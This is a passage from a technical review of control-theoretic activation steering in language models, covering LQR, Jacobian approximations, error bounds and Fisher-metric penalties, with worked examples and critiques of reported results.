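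Freeman and Kokotović proved that every pointwise minimum-norm controller is optimal for some meaningful cost, but that cost need not be the one the engineer cares about. The controller that accumulated 258 was also optimal for some meaningful cost.

A longer horizon does not always help, either. On the same oscillator, Primbs and colleagues tried their controller without any conditions based on V. It was unstable with a short horizon, nearly optimal with a longer one, and unstable again with an even longer one. Conditions based on V removed this erratic behavior. A designer of a steering method must also choose where planning stops, since the text continues after the last layer has processed the current token. Skifstad and colleagues plan only as far as the last layer for the current token and apply the controller afresh at each new token.

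### Fixed pushes and feedback

The minimum-energy pushes in the example follow a schedule of 0.4, then 0.2. Engineers call this open-loop control because nothing that happens along the way changes the schedule. A feedback rule instead computes each push from the current state. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the system, the two methods give identical pushes. Primbs points out that they come from different branches of mathematics, and that a schedule is valid for one starting point while a feedback rule is valid for all of them.

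Suppose the score on some prompt is 0.5 after layer 1 instead of the expected 0.4. The schedule still adds 0.2, so the final score is 1.2. A feedback rule that recalculates the last push as 1 minus twice the current score adds nothing, so the final score is 1. Ordinary steering with a fixed vector is open-loop, like the schedule. LiSeCo uses feedback, since the size of its push depends on the current activation, but it does not account for the effects of later layers.

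This kind of feedback still depends on the model of the next layer. If layer 2 actually triples changes instead of doubling them, the schedule and the feedback rule both end at 1.4. A local step that measures and corrects the score after layer 2 would land on 1. Local rules have the advantage of hitting the target at their own layer without any model of the network, whereas a minimum-energy solution is only as accurate as the Jacobians used to compute it.

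### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) differs from both approaches because it treats the target as something to trade against effort. With z(k) now standing for the distance from the target at layer k, it minimizes

the sum over layers of z(k)ᵀQ(k)z(k) + u(k)ᵀR(k)u(k)

plus a similar penalty on the final error. The matrix Q sets the price of errors and R sets the price of inputs.

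The solution works backward from the end. Let S(k) be the matrix for which zᵀS(k)z is the lowest cost still to come when the error at layer k is z. At the end, S is simply the price of the final error. One layer earlier, the best push minimizes its own cost plus the cost of what it leaves behind:

uᵀRu + (Az + u)ᵀS(k+1)(Az + u)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a feedback rule, and substituting that rule back in gives the matrix for the earlier layer:

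u = −Kz, with K = (S(k+1) + R)⁻¹S(k+1)A

S(k) = Q + AᵀS(k+1)(A − K)

Repeating this down to the first layer is the Riccati recursion. For example, if a layer doubles errors, and the objective gives a weight of 1 to the squared input and the squared final error and no weight to earlier errors, then K = 1. Without steering, an error of 1 would double to 2, for a penalty of 4. The rule adds −1, which leaves an error of 1 and a total penalty of 2.

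The table applies this kind of objective to the two-layer example, with a target of 1 after each layer and a penalty weight of 1 on inputs. Because the model wouldn't meet those targets without steering, the best rule here also includes a constant term.

| Price of error after layer 1 | Price of final error | Pushes | Final score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33, 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
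| 0 | 100 | 0.40, 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.97, −0.93 | 1.01 | 1.82 |

With a small penalty on the final error alone, the regulator stops short of the target to save energy. Increasing that penalty moves the solution toward the minimum-energy one. Increasing the penalties on the errors at both layers moves it toward the wasteful pushes of 1 and −1. Both problems are therefore limits of LQR, and the penalties determine which one it resembles.

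Activation-LQR uses the local minimum-norm step to define a target at each layer, but the vector it adds points along Kv, which is generally a different direction from v. The theorem about the smallest perturbation therefore applies to the target, not to the added vector. Skifstad and colleagues write that their formulation "explicitly minimizes interventions", but intervention size is only one term in the sum it minimizes, and they chose the weights in that sum by tuning.

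### Are optimal controllers robust?

LQR has a reputation for tolerating errors in its model of the system. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) showed that such regulators remain stable under a wide variety of changes to the system if they have access to its full state. In the simplest case, with one input and continuous time, the system stays stable as long as the input has at least half its intended effect.

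The guarantee has limits. *A revisit to the gain and phase margins of linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Fu, 1996) gives examples in which the regulator tolerates very little change in the gain or phase of the uncontrolled system. The guarantee also disappears when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. Steering doesn't have this last problem, because an engineer can read a model's activations exactly.

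A model's layers are separate steps, so the discrete-time stability margins are the relevant ones. Shaked (1986) found in *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator* that these margins depend on the system's own matrices. A system with one coordinate shows why. Suppose each step multiplies an error by a, which is greater than 1, and the controller subtracts K times the error. If the input has m times its intended effect, each step multiplies the error by a − mK. The error shrinks only when a − mK is between −1 and 1, so m has to be between (a − 1)/K and (a + 1)/K.

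For a = 2, a regulator that penalizes errors very heavily has K close to 2 and tolerates values of m from 0.5 to 1.5. One that penalizes inputs very heavily has K = 1.5 and tolerates 0.67 to 2. The second uses smaller inputs for the same error, which shifts the tolerable range upward but leaves its top at three times its bottom. The smaller input makes the controller safer if the input turns out stronger than expected, but less safe if it turns out weaker.

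These margins also concern stability over unlimited time, while a single pass through a language model ends after a few dozen layers. And they depend on feedback, which corrects the error when the model of the network is wrong. A fixed vector has no feedback and therefore no such margin, even if it was derived from a minimum-energy problem.

### What does the energy stand for?

In engineering, input energy often corresponds to something scarce. A current through a resistor produces heat in proportion to the current squared, and a battery has to supply that energy. Umezu and Sato justify using energy on the grounds that physical limits cap the input, so states that need less energy are easier to reach. This reasoning doesn't apply to activations, because adding a vector of length 100 takes exactly as many operations as adding one of length 1.

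Squaring also favors spreading a push over many layers, whether or not this helps. Suppose 32 layers pass every change on untouched. One push of length 1 at the start has an energy of 1, while 32 pushes of length 1/32 in the same direction produce the same final activation with a total energy of 1/32. If we minimized the sum of the lengths instead of the sum of their squares, these two plans would be equally good. In the two-layer example, a single push of 0.5 after layer 1 would then be better than the pushes of 0.4 and 0.2, whose lengths add up to 0.6.

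The units matter just as much, because activations grow with depth. Suppose activations in the two-layer example are ten times as long after layer 2 as after layer 1. If we minimize the sum of the squared lengths of the pushes, each measured relative to the length of the activation it changes, the optimal pushes for the same network and target change from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.02 and 0.96. Almost all of the pushing now happens at the end, whereas minimizing absolute length put the larger push early to exploit the doubling.

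Yaegashi and colleagues address the same issue for quantum systems. They note that if only the units of an input change, the energy measure has to change in the opposite way to keep the result the same. Their method is meant to depend on how strongly each input acts per unit of energy, and the equipment determines what a unit of energy is. A language model has no equipment to determine this, so whoever steers it has to choose how to measure the size of a push in each direction and at each layer. They could use plain Euclidean length or the change the push causes in the model's next-token probabilities.

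## How well does a linear model of the residual stream predict the effect of steering?

Minimum-energy control and LQR both need a Jacobian for every layer. A transformer isn't linear, so its Jacobians change with the prompt and as steering moves the activation. Recomputing them for every token would be very slow. Activation-LQR uses one fixed set for all prompts, which works only if these changes are small enough to ignore.

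### How Activation-LQR works

At each layer, Skifstad and colleagues take the difference between the mean activations of two sets of prompts, such as harmless and toxic ones. If this difference has length μ and direction v, the layer's target score, or setpoint, is λμ, with λ as the tunable strength. They then compute each layer's Jacobian at the mean activation of the desired set, and run the Riccati recursion from the last layer back to the first to obtain a gain matrix K for each layer. All of this happens once, before the model writes anything. During generation, the method reads the last token's activation h as it enters each layer and adds

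u = (λμ − v·h) Kv

to that layer's output. Neither K nor v depends on the prompt, so Kv is a fixed vector. The feedback determines only how far to push along it, and whether to push forward or backward.

The bracket multiplied by v is the local minimum-norm step, and K converts that step into a push that minimizes a different objective. Skifstad and colleagues tuned the weights in that objective for low toxicity and varied text. Suppose a layer doubles errors in the first coordinate and halves them in the second, and the objective weights errors and pushes equally. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and the score is 2 below its target, the local minimum-norm step is (1.2, 1.6). Activation-LQR adds (1.2, 0.4), which is smaller in the second coordinate because the layer will halve the error there.

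LQR theory also assumes that an activation on target at one layer would reach the next layer's target without a push, and the controller is optimal for its own cost only if this holds. Activation-LQR sets each layer's target separately, so the assumption may fail. Suppose a layer doubles the score, the target is 1 both before and after it, and a heavy penalty on errors makes K close to 2. An activation with a score of 0 receives a push of about 2, and an activation with a score of 1 receives none. Both end at about 2 and miss the target.

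### Do different prompts have similar Jacobians?

To justify reusing the gains, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared every pair. Any matrix breaks down into input directions, the gain along each, and the output directions that they map to. The comparison keeps the m directions with the highest gain:

similarity = ‖(U₁Σ₁)ᵀ(U₂Σ₂)‖* / (‖Σ₁‖ ‖Σ₂‖)

Here U holds a Jacobian's output directions, Σ holds its gains, and ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If all the gains were equal, the similarity would be the average cosine of the angles between the two sets of output directions.

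For unrelated prompts, the similarity between their matrices reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. For prompts that were all about clouds, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. As cosines, these values correspond to angles of 37 and 60 degrees. Random matrices were much less similar, so the matrices for different prompts do share some structure. But they agreed least in the middle layers, where steering often works best (around layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B).

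The measure also leaves out the input directions. Suppose one Jacobian triples a push along the first coordinate and maps a push along the second to zero, while another triples a push along the second, maps a push along the first to zero, and has the same output direction. Their similarity is 1, although a push along the first coordinate has an effect only under the first Jacobian. Two Jacobians also score 1 if one is twice the other, or its exact negative. A high score therefore means that a layer tends to produce changes in the same directions for different prompts, but the controller relies on the same push having the same effect.

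A stricter measure is the size of the difference between two Jacobians, divided by their average size. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, used it to compare Jacobians across 20 prompts in a video generation model, and found much smaller differences than between random matrices. But random matrices are an easy baseline to beat, because every layer's Jacobian includes an identity term that is the same for every prompt. If the rest of the Jacobian were a tenth as large as the identity and unrelated from one prompt to the next, two prompts' Jacobians would still differ by only 14%, compared with 141% for two unrelated random matrices of equal size.

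Researchers also use averaged Jacobians to read activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which replaces all later layers with a single matrix averaged over many prompts and token positions. It shows which tokens an activation makes more likely. According to *U-Space* (2026), a lens made from only ten prompts outperforms established alternatives. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) objects that the average mixes positions where the model is doing very different things, and instead sorts activations into eight clusters and computes an average Jacobian for each. These lenses show that an average Jacobian contains useful information, but ranking tokens takes less accuracy than calculating how far to push an activation.

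### Does the prediction hold for pushes of realistic size?

Let J be the Jacobian for the current prompt and J₀ the one that the controller uses for all prompts. The true effect of a push δ is

J₀δ + (J − J₀)δ + terms that grow with ‖δ‖²

Halving the perturbation quarters the error from the network's curvature around a prompt, but only halves the error from using another prompt's Jacobian. The steering effect also halves, so the second error stays the same relative to the effect, however small the perturbation is. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* recommends small perturbations because they keep the linear approximation valid. This is correct for curvature around one prompt, but it does not help with differences between prompts.

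*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) bounds both kinds of error for a method that turns changes in a model's weights into steering vectors. The method averages the Jacobian over many activations, since the mean is the single matrix with the least squared error. How much individual Jacobians differ from the mean depends on how widely the activations are spread and how quickly the Jacobian changes between them. That rate of change is given by the model's second derivatives, which also bound the curvature error. The training procedure therefore penalizes estimates of these derivatives, and the resulting steering vectors were more accurate.

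To test the linear approximation directly, one has to apply perturbations of increasing size. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) does this for image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into vectors. It compares the actual change in the output with the change that the Jacobian predicts, using the ratio of their sizes and the cosine of the angle between them. Both equal 1 for tiny perturbations, and the linear model stops working where they drift away from 1.

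*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on models that predict both future video and a robot's actions. The random pushes were scaled to the length of the activation. The size ratio and cosine stayed close to 1, but these measurements compared whole activations instead of changes. Suppose the next activation would have been (10, 0) without a push, the push actually changes it by (0, 1), and the linear model predicts a change of (0, −1). The actual activation, (10, 1), and the predicted one, (10, −1), have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.98, even though the predicted change has the wrong sign. The test also covered one layer at a time and used random directions, whereas a steering method pushes repeatedly in chosen directions.

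Another approach is to recompute the Jacobian as the steering vector grows, rather than rely on a single one. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) did this in *Activation Flow*, using models set up to give wrong answers on purpose. They looked for one vector that, when added to the activations of up to 40 questions, would raise each correct answer's logit to 5 above the highest wrong one. Their procedure takes many small steps, each the shortest that produces the required change according to the current Jacobian. In the limit of very small steps, it reaches the target logits exactly.

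A variant that kept only the Jacobian's five strongest directions generally missed the targets, but in 16 of 18 settings it gave higher accuracy on new questions than hitting the targets exactly. With 40 labeled questions, it raised average accuracy from 5% to 85%. In one Qwen model, the smallest linear step calculated from a single question raised accuracy from 4% to 59%.

Recomputing an estimated Jacobian can reduce accuracy. *FishBack* (2026) describes a steering method that takes 30 steps and estimates the Jacobian once, at the start. Estimating it again at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, because the noise in each new estimate outweighed the benefit of having a current one.

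### A bound on the error

Errors at one layer pass to the next, so Skifstad and colleagues also derived a bound on how they accumulate. They follow the distance δ between the current activation and a reference, which is the mean activation of the desired prompts. When the controller responds to the whole of δ,

δ(k+1) = (A − K)δ(k) + r(k) − ε(k)

Here A is the layer's Jacobian at the reference, r is the error from linearizing the layer, and ε arises because the mean activation at one layer does not map exactly to the mean at the next. The proof assumes that ‖r‖ is at most (L/2)‖δ‖² near the reference, for some constant L that measures the layer's curvature.

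In one coordinate, let A − K = 0.5 and L = 1, and ignore ε. A distance of 0.5 is then at most 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 after one layer and about 0.26 after two. For a distance of 2, the bound allows growth to 3 and then to 6. The bound therefore guarantees that feedback shrinks small errors, but it doesn't rule out growth in large ones.

The distance δ includes both the effect of steering and every other difference between the current prompt and the average one, so δ can be large even when the steering perturbation is small. If a prompt's activation is far from the mean, the linear model may be inaccurate even before steering.

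Skifstad and colleagues checked the bound on ten runs of Gemma-2-2B, and the error stayed below it at every layer. They estimated L from the largest value they observed, so another prompt could give a larger one. The bound became looser with unusual inputs, such as a Japanese prompt paired with a tracking reference taken from computer code, but the actual error remained stable.

The check also used a controller that responds to the whole distance, whereas the steering formula responds only to the score along v. A second bound, on the error in that score, assumes that the reference already has the target score, λμ, at each layer. But the mean of the desired prompts scores μ more than the mean of the others, so its score would equal λμ only by coincidence. The bounds explain when feedback should work, but they do not guarantee the accuracy of the steering rule that Skifstad and colleagues use.

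### Results and costs

Activation-LQR greatly reduces toxic text. Skifstad and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 prompts five times and used a classifier to count toxic continuations. They also tested truthfulness with questions based on common misconceptions, and scored each model by multiplying its share of truthful answers by its share of informative ones. The table shows each result before and after steering. It also shows steering's side effects, measured by perplexity for the toxicity test and by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, for the truthfulness test.

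| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | Truthfulness score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9% → 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% → 0.12% | 8.96 → 22.35 | 41.6 → 60.6 | 67.8% → 65.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7% → 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 8.30 → 9.01 | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8% → 71.7% |
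| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% → 0.22% | 8.61 → 8.83 | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8% → 75.4% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, toxicity fell from 5.64% to 1.12% and perplexity barely changed. Fluency fell more in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, Mean-AcT, a simpler method that shifts activations by an average difference, left 0.50% of continuations toxic, and perplexity stayed at 8.70. Activation-LQR reduced toxicity further but had a perplexity of 12.26, so the better choice depends on the use.

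Activation-LQR improved truthfulness most in the two largest Qwen models, but these models also lost about seven points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A competing method, ODESteer, raised the 14-billion-parameter model's truthfulness score to 71.6 and kept MMLU at 78.1%. Activation-LQR scored five points higher than ODESteer on truthfulness and six points lower on MMLU. Skifstad and colleagues took the steering directions from the multiple-choice version of the same truthfulness benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on other questions.

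The behavior did not change in proportion to the steering strength λ, even where the linear model worked well enough for control. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories toward football and churches at once, 14% of the stories involved football at λ = 0.5, 61% at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 2.

### Does the comparison with PID isolate the benefit of small pushes?

Skifstad and colleagues attribute the method's advantage to optimal control, which they expect to keep pushes small. Their main evidence is a comparison with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller that has the same setpoints. A PID controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error, and it needs no Jacobians. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), which applied PID to steering, treats whatever the linear model misses as a disturbance of limited size.

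With the same setpoints, the PID controller had a stronger effect than Activation-LQR. On highly toxic prompts, Gemma-2-2B wrote toxic text 33% of the time without steering. At λ = 1, PID lowered this to 4.5% and Activation-LQR to 12.4%. PID remained slightly more effective up to λ = 1.5, but from λ = 2 it made most models' text incoherent, while Activation-LQR still worked at λ = 2.5.

The same value of λ therefore does not have the same effect in both methods. It is fairer to compare their text quality at matched levels of toxicity, as the next table does with settings from the same experiment. Quality here is the share of word pairs that are distinct, which drops when text becomes repetitive.

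| Model | Distinct pairs, unsteered | PID: toxicity, distinct pairs | Activation-LQR: toxicity, distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 1.0%, 0.40 | 0.8%, 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.4%, 0.58 | 1.0%, 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.63 | 4.7%, 0.58 | 4.2%, 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 2.7%, 0.54 | 1.3%, 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.65 | 1.0%, 0.63 | 1.5%, 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.0%, 0.67 | 0.0%, 0.76 |

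Activation-LQR does better in four models, and PID does better in the two Gemma models. The ranking can also change with the amount of steering. At about 7% toxicity in Llama-3.2-1B, PID's text was more varied than Activation-LQR's (0.60 against 0.54).

Even if one controller clearly did better, that would not show that smaller pushes were the reason. The two controllers also push in different directions and spread their pushes differently over the layers. Skifstad and colleagues do not report the length of the vectors either one added. Varying the weights inside Activation-LQR does not isolate the effect of push size either. A higher weight on errors led to stronger steering, less toxicity and more repetitive text, so the size of the push and its effect on behavior changed together.

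### Video and robot models

Linear control becomes harder when activations are very large. In the video model Wan 2.1, one activation has about 88 million coordinates, and a full Jacobian would need more than 30 petabytes. Hong and colleagues therefore keep only 64 directions, chosen to capture the differences between prompts with and without an unwanted feature, and run LQR on those. Their error bound has a separate term for the part of the feature outside these directions, and the controller cannot reduce that term.

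Their method lowered the share of videos with unsafe content from 36.9% to 14.6%, while the best of three other methods reached 26.1%. The steered videos also resembled the originals less, with a similarity of 0.61 compared with 0.67 to 0.83 for the other methods. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since removing violence or nudity changes a video, and the method with the highest similarity left 36.3% of videos unsafe, almost the same share as before. Still, the result gives little support to the claim that the controller works by "applying only the minimum-norm perturbation needed to reach" the setpoint. As in Activation-LQR, the minimum-norm step defines the error, and tuned weights determine the perturbation the controller applies.

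Steering can correct for disturbances that a robot model handles badly, such as a shifted camera. The table gives success rates for the robot model Cosmos-Policy from a study by Hong and colleagues, with 150 trials per entry.

| Disturbance | Unsteered | Fixed steering vector | LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Starting position of the gripper | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
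| Noise in the camera image | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |

Each rate has a standard error of about four points, so the gaps of nine or ten points between the two steering methods are suggestive but not conclusive. With image noise, the fixed vector did better, although it worked only within a narrow range of strengths. Its success rate fell from 67% to 33% when the strength rose by half, and to zero when it doubled.

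In another robot model, LingBot-VA, LQR changed average success by only three points in either direction. Activations from normal and disturbed runs overlapped in that model, with no simple boundary between them. Even an accurate linear model of the layers, which can predict how a perturbation will move through the network, cannot provide a useful steering direction if the activations do not contain one.

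## Does a shorter perturbation change the model's output less?

A Jacobian can predict both how far a perturbation moves one score and how much it changes everything else the model might write next, so it can be used to compare perturbations that have the same effect on the score. The shortest of these is usually not the one that disturbs the model's predictions least. In the most direct test, the shortest perturbation caused 1.3 to 2.5 times as much unwanted change as the least disruptive one at most of the layers tested.

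### From a perturbation to a change in probabilities

Let J be the Jacobian from the steered layer to the final vector, which the model multiplies by its output matrix W to get the logits. W has one row, w_t, for each token t. A perturbation δ changes the final vector by about Jδ, so it changes the logit of token t by

s_t = w_t·Jδ

Softmax then multiplies each probability p(t) by a factor proportional to e^(s_t). Inserting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

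KL = log( Σ p(t) e^(s_t) ) − Σ p(t) s_t

For small changes, the first term is roughly the mean of s plus half its variance, with each token weighted by its probability. The second term cancels the mean, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ Var(s)

In the earlier example of two tokens at 50% each, the shift to 60% and 40% moves their logits by 0.2 in opposite directions, so the formula gives the correct value, 0.02. For the shift to 90% and 10%, it gives 0.60, but the correct value is 0.51.

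Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The formula correctly predicts zero KL divergence in this case, since the change has no variance. It also predicts very little divergence when steering changes the logits of unlikely tokens, and sometimes that prediction is too low. For example, if a token has a probability of one in a million and steering raises its logit by 10, the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.00005. The token's probability actually rises to about 2%, and the true divergence is 0.022.

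Since the variance is a quadratic function of δ, we can write the cost with a matrix:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

Here H is the covariance of the rows of W under the model's current predictions:

H = Σ p(t)(w_t − w̄)(w_t − w̄)ᵀ

with w̄ as the average row. H is the Fisher information of the softmax, and measures how much a change in the final vector alters the probabilities. Multiplying by J on both sides carries that measure back to the steered layer, so *FishBack* calls G the pullback Fisher metric.

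### The step that changes the output least

Let q be the concept gradient and ρ the wanted rise in the concept score. The least disruptive perturbation minimizes ½δᵀGδ subject to q·δ = ρ. At the minimum, Gδ must be a multiple of q, so

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

This is the weighted minimum-norm step with G as the matrix that weights the norm, whereas Nguyen and colleagues base their weighting on activation statistics. If G is the identity, the formula reduces to the downstream minimum-norm step.

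In an earlier example, the later layers tripled the first coordinate and cut the second to a tenth, and the final score lay along (0.6, 0.8). The shortest push that raised the score by 1 was (0.55, 0.02), which changes the final vector by (1.66, 0.00). If H is the identity, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared length of the final change, here 2.77. The push that raises the score by 1 with the least KL divergence is (0.2, 8). It changes the final vector by (0.6, 0.8), which has a squared length of 1. This push is 14 times as long as the shortest one, but its KL divergence is 64% lower.

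The shortest perturbation is short because it changes the coordinate that later layers amplify. Those layers also amplify its side effects, which its length at the steered layer doesn't measure.

How much the plain norm loses depends on q as well as G. The ratio of the two costs is

(qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / ‖q‖⁴

This ratio equals 1 when q is an eigenvector of G. Its upper limit is about a quarter of G's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the example, the condition number is 900, so the ratio could be as high as about 225, but it is only 2.77 because q lies almost entirely along one axis.

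### Tests in language models

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact solution at the last layer, where there is no Jacobian to estimate and no need for a second-order approximation. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the final vector is the change in the average row w̄ from its starting value. At the constrained minimum, this gradient must point along the concept probe β. The best perturbation therefore shifts w̄ by a multiple of β, while ordinary steering shifts the final vector itself by a multiple of β.

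Both methods were tested on Gemma-3-4B with a prompt about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Both moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", as intended, but ordinary steering also moved a good deal of probability to the unrelated token "to" along the way. Across several concepts, the exact method preserved unrelated predictions better. Ordinary steering sometimes did well too, typically when almost all the probability was already on the concept's word pairs and the steering vector was a mean difference between activations. In those cases, little probability leaked to other tokens, although the ranking of those tokens could still change.

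Few people steer at the last layer. *FishBack* extends the comparison to intermediate layers of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Its three concepts are changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". The prompts are web text, cut off where the model's three most likely next tokens are all forms of the listed verbs and have a combined probability of at least 70%. Each concept has 50 prompts for GPT-2 and Llama, and 100 for Qwen.

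Each method steered until the new verb form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the combined probability of the old and new forms. The comparison then used the KL divergence over all other tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. A search between steps found the point where each method reached the target exactly, so no method could get a lower divergence by steering less.

To isolate the effect of the metric, the experiment included a version with G replaced by the identity. This version recalculates q at every step and moves along it, so it applies the downstream minimum-norm step repeatedly. The table shows how much more off-target KL this version and contrastive activation addition each caused than the version with G.

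| Model and layers | Plain norm: median ratio | Middle half of cases | Cases where G did better | Contrastive activation addition: median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layers 3 to 11 | 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.82 | 80% | 1.42 |
| Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | 1.79 | 0.90 to 5.13 | 70% | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 | 2.45 | 1.38 to 4.84 | 87% | 1.77 |

Each set of ratios includes only the cases where both methods in the comparison reached the target. The two sets therefore cover different cases, and comparing them doesn't show whether the plain norm beats contrastive activation addition.

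The gentler steps were also longer. The exact solution can require impractically large pushes, as in the example above, so the method fixes the angle between its step and q. In the 8B models this angle is 60 degrees, which makes each step twice as long as a step along q that raises the score by the same amount. In GPT-2 Small the angle is about 73 degrees, and each step is 3.3 times as long.

The KL formula holds only for small changes, but the direction it gives seems to stay accurate for larger ones. In small artificial models, where the exact least-KL direction can be computed, the formula's direction was almost parallel to it (cosine of at least 0.997). The steps had a median size of 82 to 1,183 times the limit within which the KL estimate is guaranteed to be accurate.

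The Jacobian J also affects off-target KL. When the experiment used H at the intermediate layers without carrying it back through J, off-target KL was 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as with G in GPT-2 Small, and 1.4 to 3.6 times as high in Qwen. In Llama, too few cases reached all four targets to draw a conclusion.

The evidence has some gaps. The proof concerns the change in the whole next-token distribution, but the measurements left out the verb forms themselves, which had at least 70% of the probability at the start. A method could therefore swap "maintain" for "operate" without increasing the measured change. In Qwen, steering along q reached 23 to 36% of the targets, compared with 68 to 75% for the version with G, so the ratio of 2.45 describes only the minority of cases in which the plain norm worked.

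The experiments also measured only one next token for one family of grammatical concepts. Approximating G in an 8B model also takes more computation than q, the equivalent of about 280 partial forward passes before the first step, compared with one backward pass.

### Why the gap closed at deep layers

At layer 24 of Llama and layer 27 of Qwen, about three quarters of the way through each network, the plain norm no longer did significantly worse. Each layer had 18 comparisons, one for each combination of three concepts and six alternative methods. In Llama, the number that significantly favored G fell from 10 at the middle layer to 1 at the deepest layer tested. In Qwen, it fell from 18 to 2.

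All the measured metrics were far from the identity. In GPT-2 Small, approximating G by any multiple of the identity left an error more than 97% as large as G. The effective rank, which would be 768 if every direction mattered equally, was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In the 8B models, it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096 dimensions, although that calculation included only the 50 directions the approximation kept.

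*FishBack* attributes the closing gap to a more even metric at deep layers, which leaves less to correct. Qwen fits this explanation, since its condition number fell from 18,000 at layer 18 to 2,900 at layer 27. But Llama's condition number barely changed between layers 16 and 24 (from 4,000 to 3,900), even though the gap almost closed. GPT-2 Small had condition numbers in the tens of millions and the smallest median gap of the three models, so the condition number is a poor predictor of the gap.

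The position of q relative to G is a better predictor, at least in the 8B models. At their deepest layers, a measure of how strongly the output responds to the concept direction had rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62 with the benefit of using G. In GPT-2 Small's deepest layer, the correlation was −0.41, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The fixed angle may also have contributed. At the deepest 8B layers, the unadjusted solution was only 30 to 35 degrees from q, but the method still turned its step by 60 degrees, so the sideways part of the step was 2.5 to 3 times as large as in that solution. According to the second-order formula, a sideways part more than twice the ideal size is worse than none. But the sideways part was already about twice the ideal size at the middle layers, where the method clearly beat the plain norm, so the fixed angle can't be the whole explanation.

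### Penalizing output change instead of length

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the same geometry to limit steering while a model writes. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector u_t to the last hidden state at each position t of the response. It samples several responses, scores them with a reward, and adjusts the vectors to maximize

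expected reward − λ · ½ Σ u_tᵀF_t u_t

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_t is the matrix H from above, averaged over text that the unsteered model writes. No layers come between u_t and the output matrix, so J drops out.

They also prove that the KL divergence at one position is at most ½σ²‖u_t‖², where σ is the largest factor by which the output matrix stretches any vector. A sufficiently short perturbation at the last layer therefore can't change the next-token distribution much. But σ comes from the direction with the strongest effect, and perturbations in other directions can change the distribution far less than the bound allows. The bound therefore doesn't show that the shorter of two perturbations changes the output less.

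When steering changes one token in a response, it also changes the text on which later predictions depend. MISVO's penalty leaves this effect out. Entesari and colleagues show that the penalty's gradient still matches the gradient of the KL divergence over the whole response, with an error that shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size. This result holds for small perturbations and a fixed output length. The error bound grows with the number of steered positions, so a perturbation small enough for a ten-token answer may not be small enough for a thousand-token one.

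MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, including one tie. It was compared with AISP, a steering method that tries random perturbations and weights them by reward, and with choosing the best of an equal number of unsteered samples. On open-ended prompts, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 10.25 with MISVO, 10.00 with AISP and 9.81 with unsteered samples, while Llama-3-8B scored higher with AISP (11.07) than with MISVO (10.80). On programming problems, MISVO raised the share of tests passed from 70.3% to 73.9% in the smallest model and tied with unsteered sampling at 73.3% in Llama-3-8B. The same reward model guided the search and graded the open-ended answers, so some of the gains on those prompts may reflect the reward model's quirks.

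A smaller experiment compared penalties on 100 prompts. The table gives the combined length of all the vectors in a response and the KL divergence summed over the response's positions, measured on text from the unsteered model.

| Method | Reward | Combined length | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 unsteered samples | 8.89 | none | none |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
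| Penalty on squared length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 304 |

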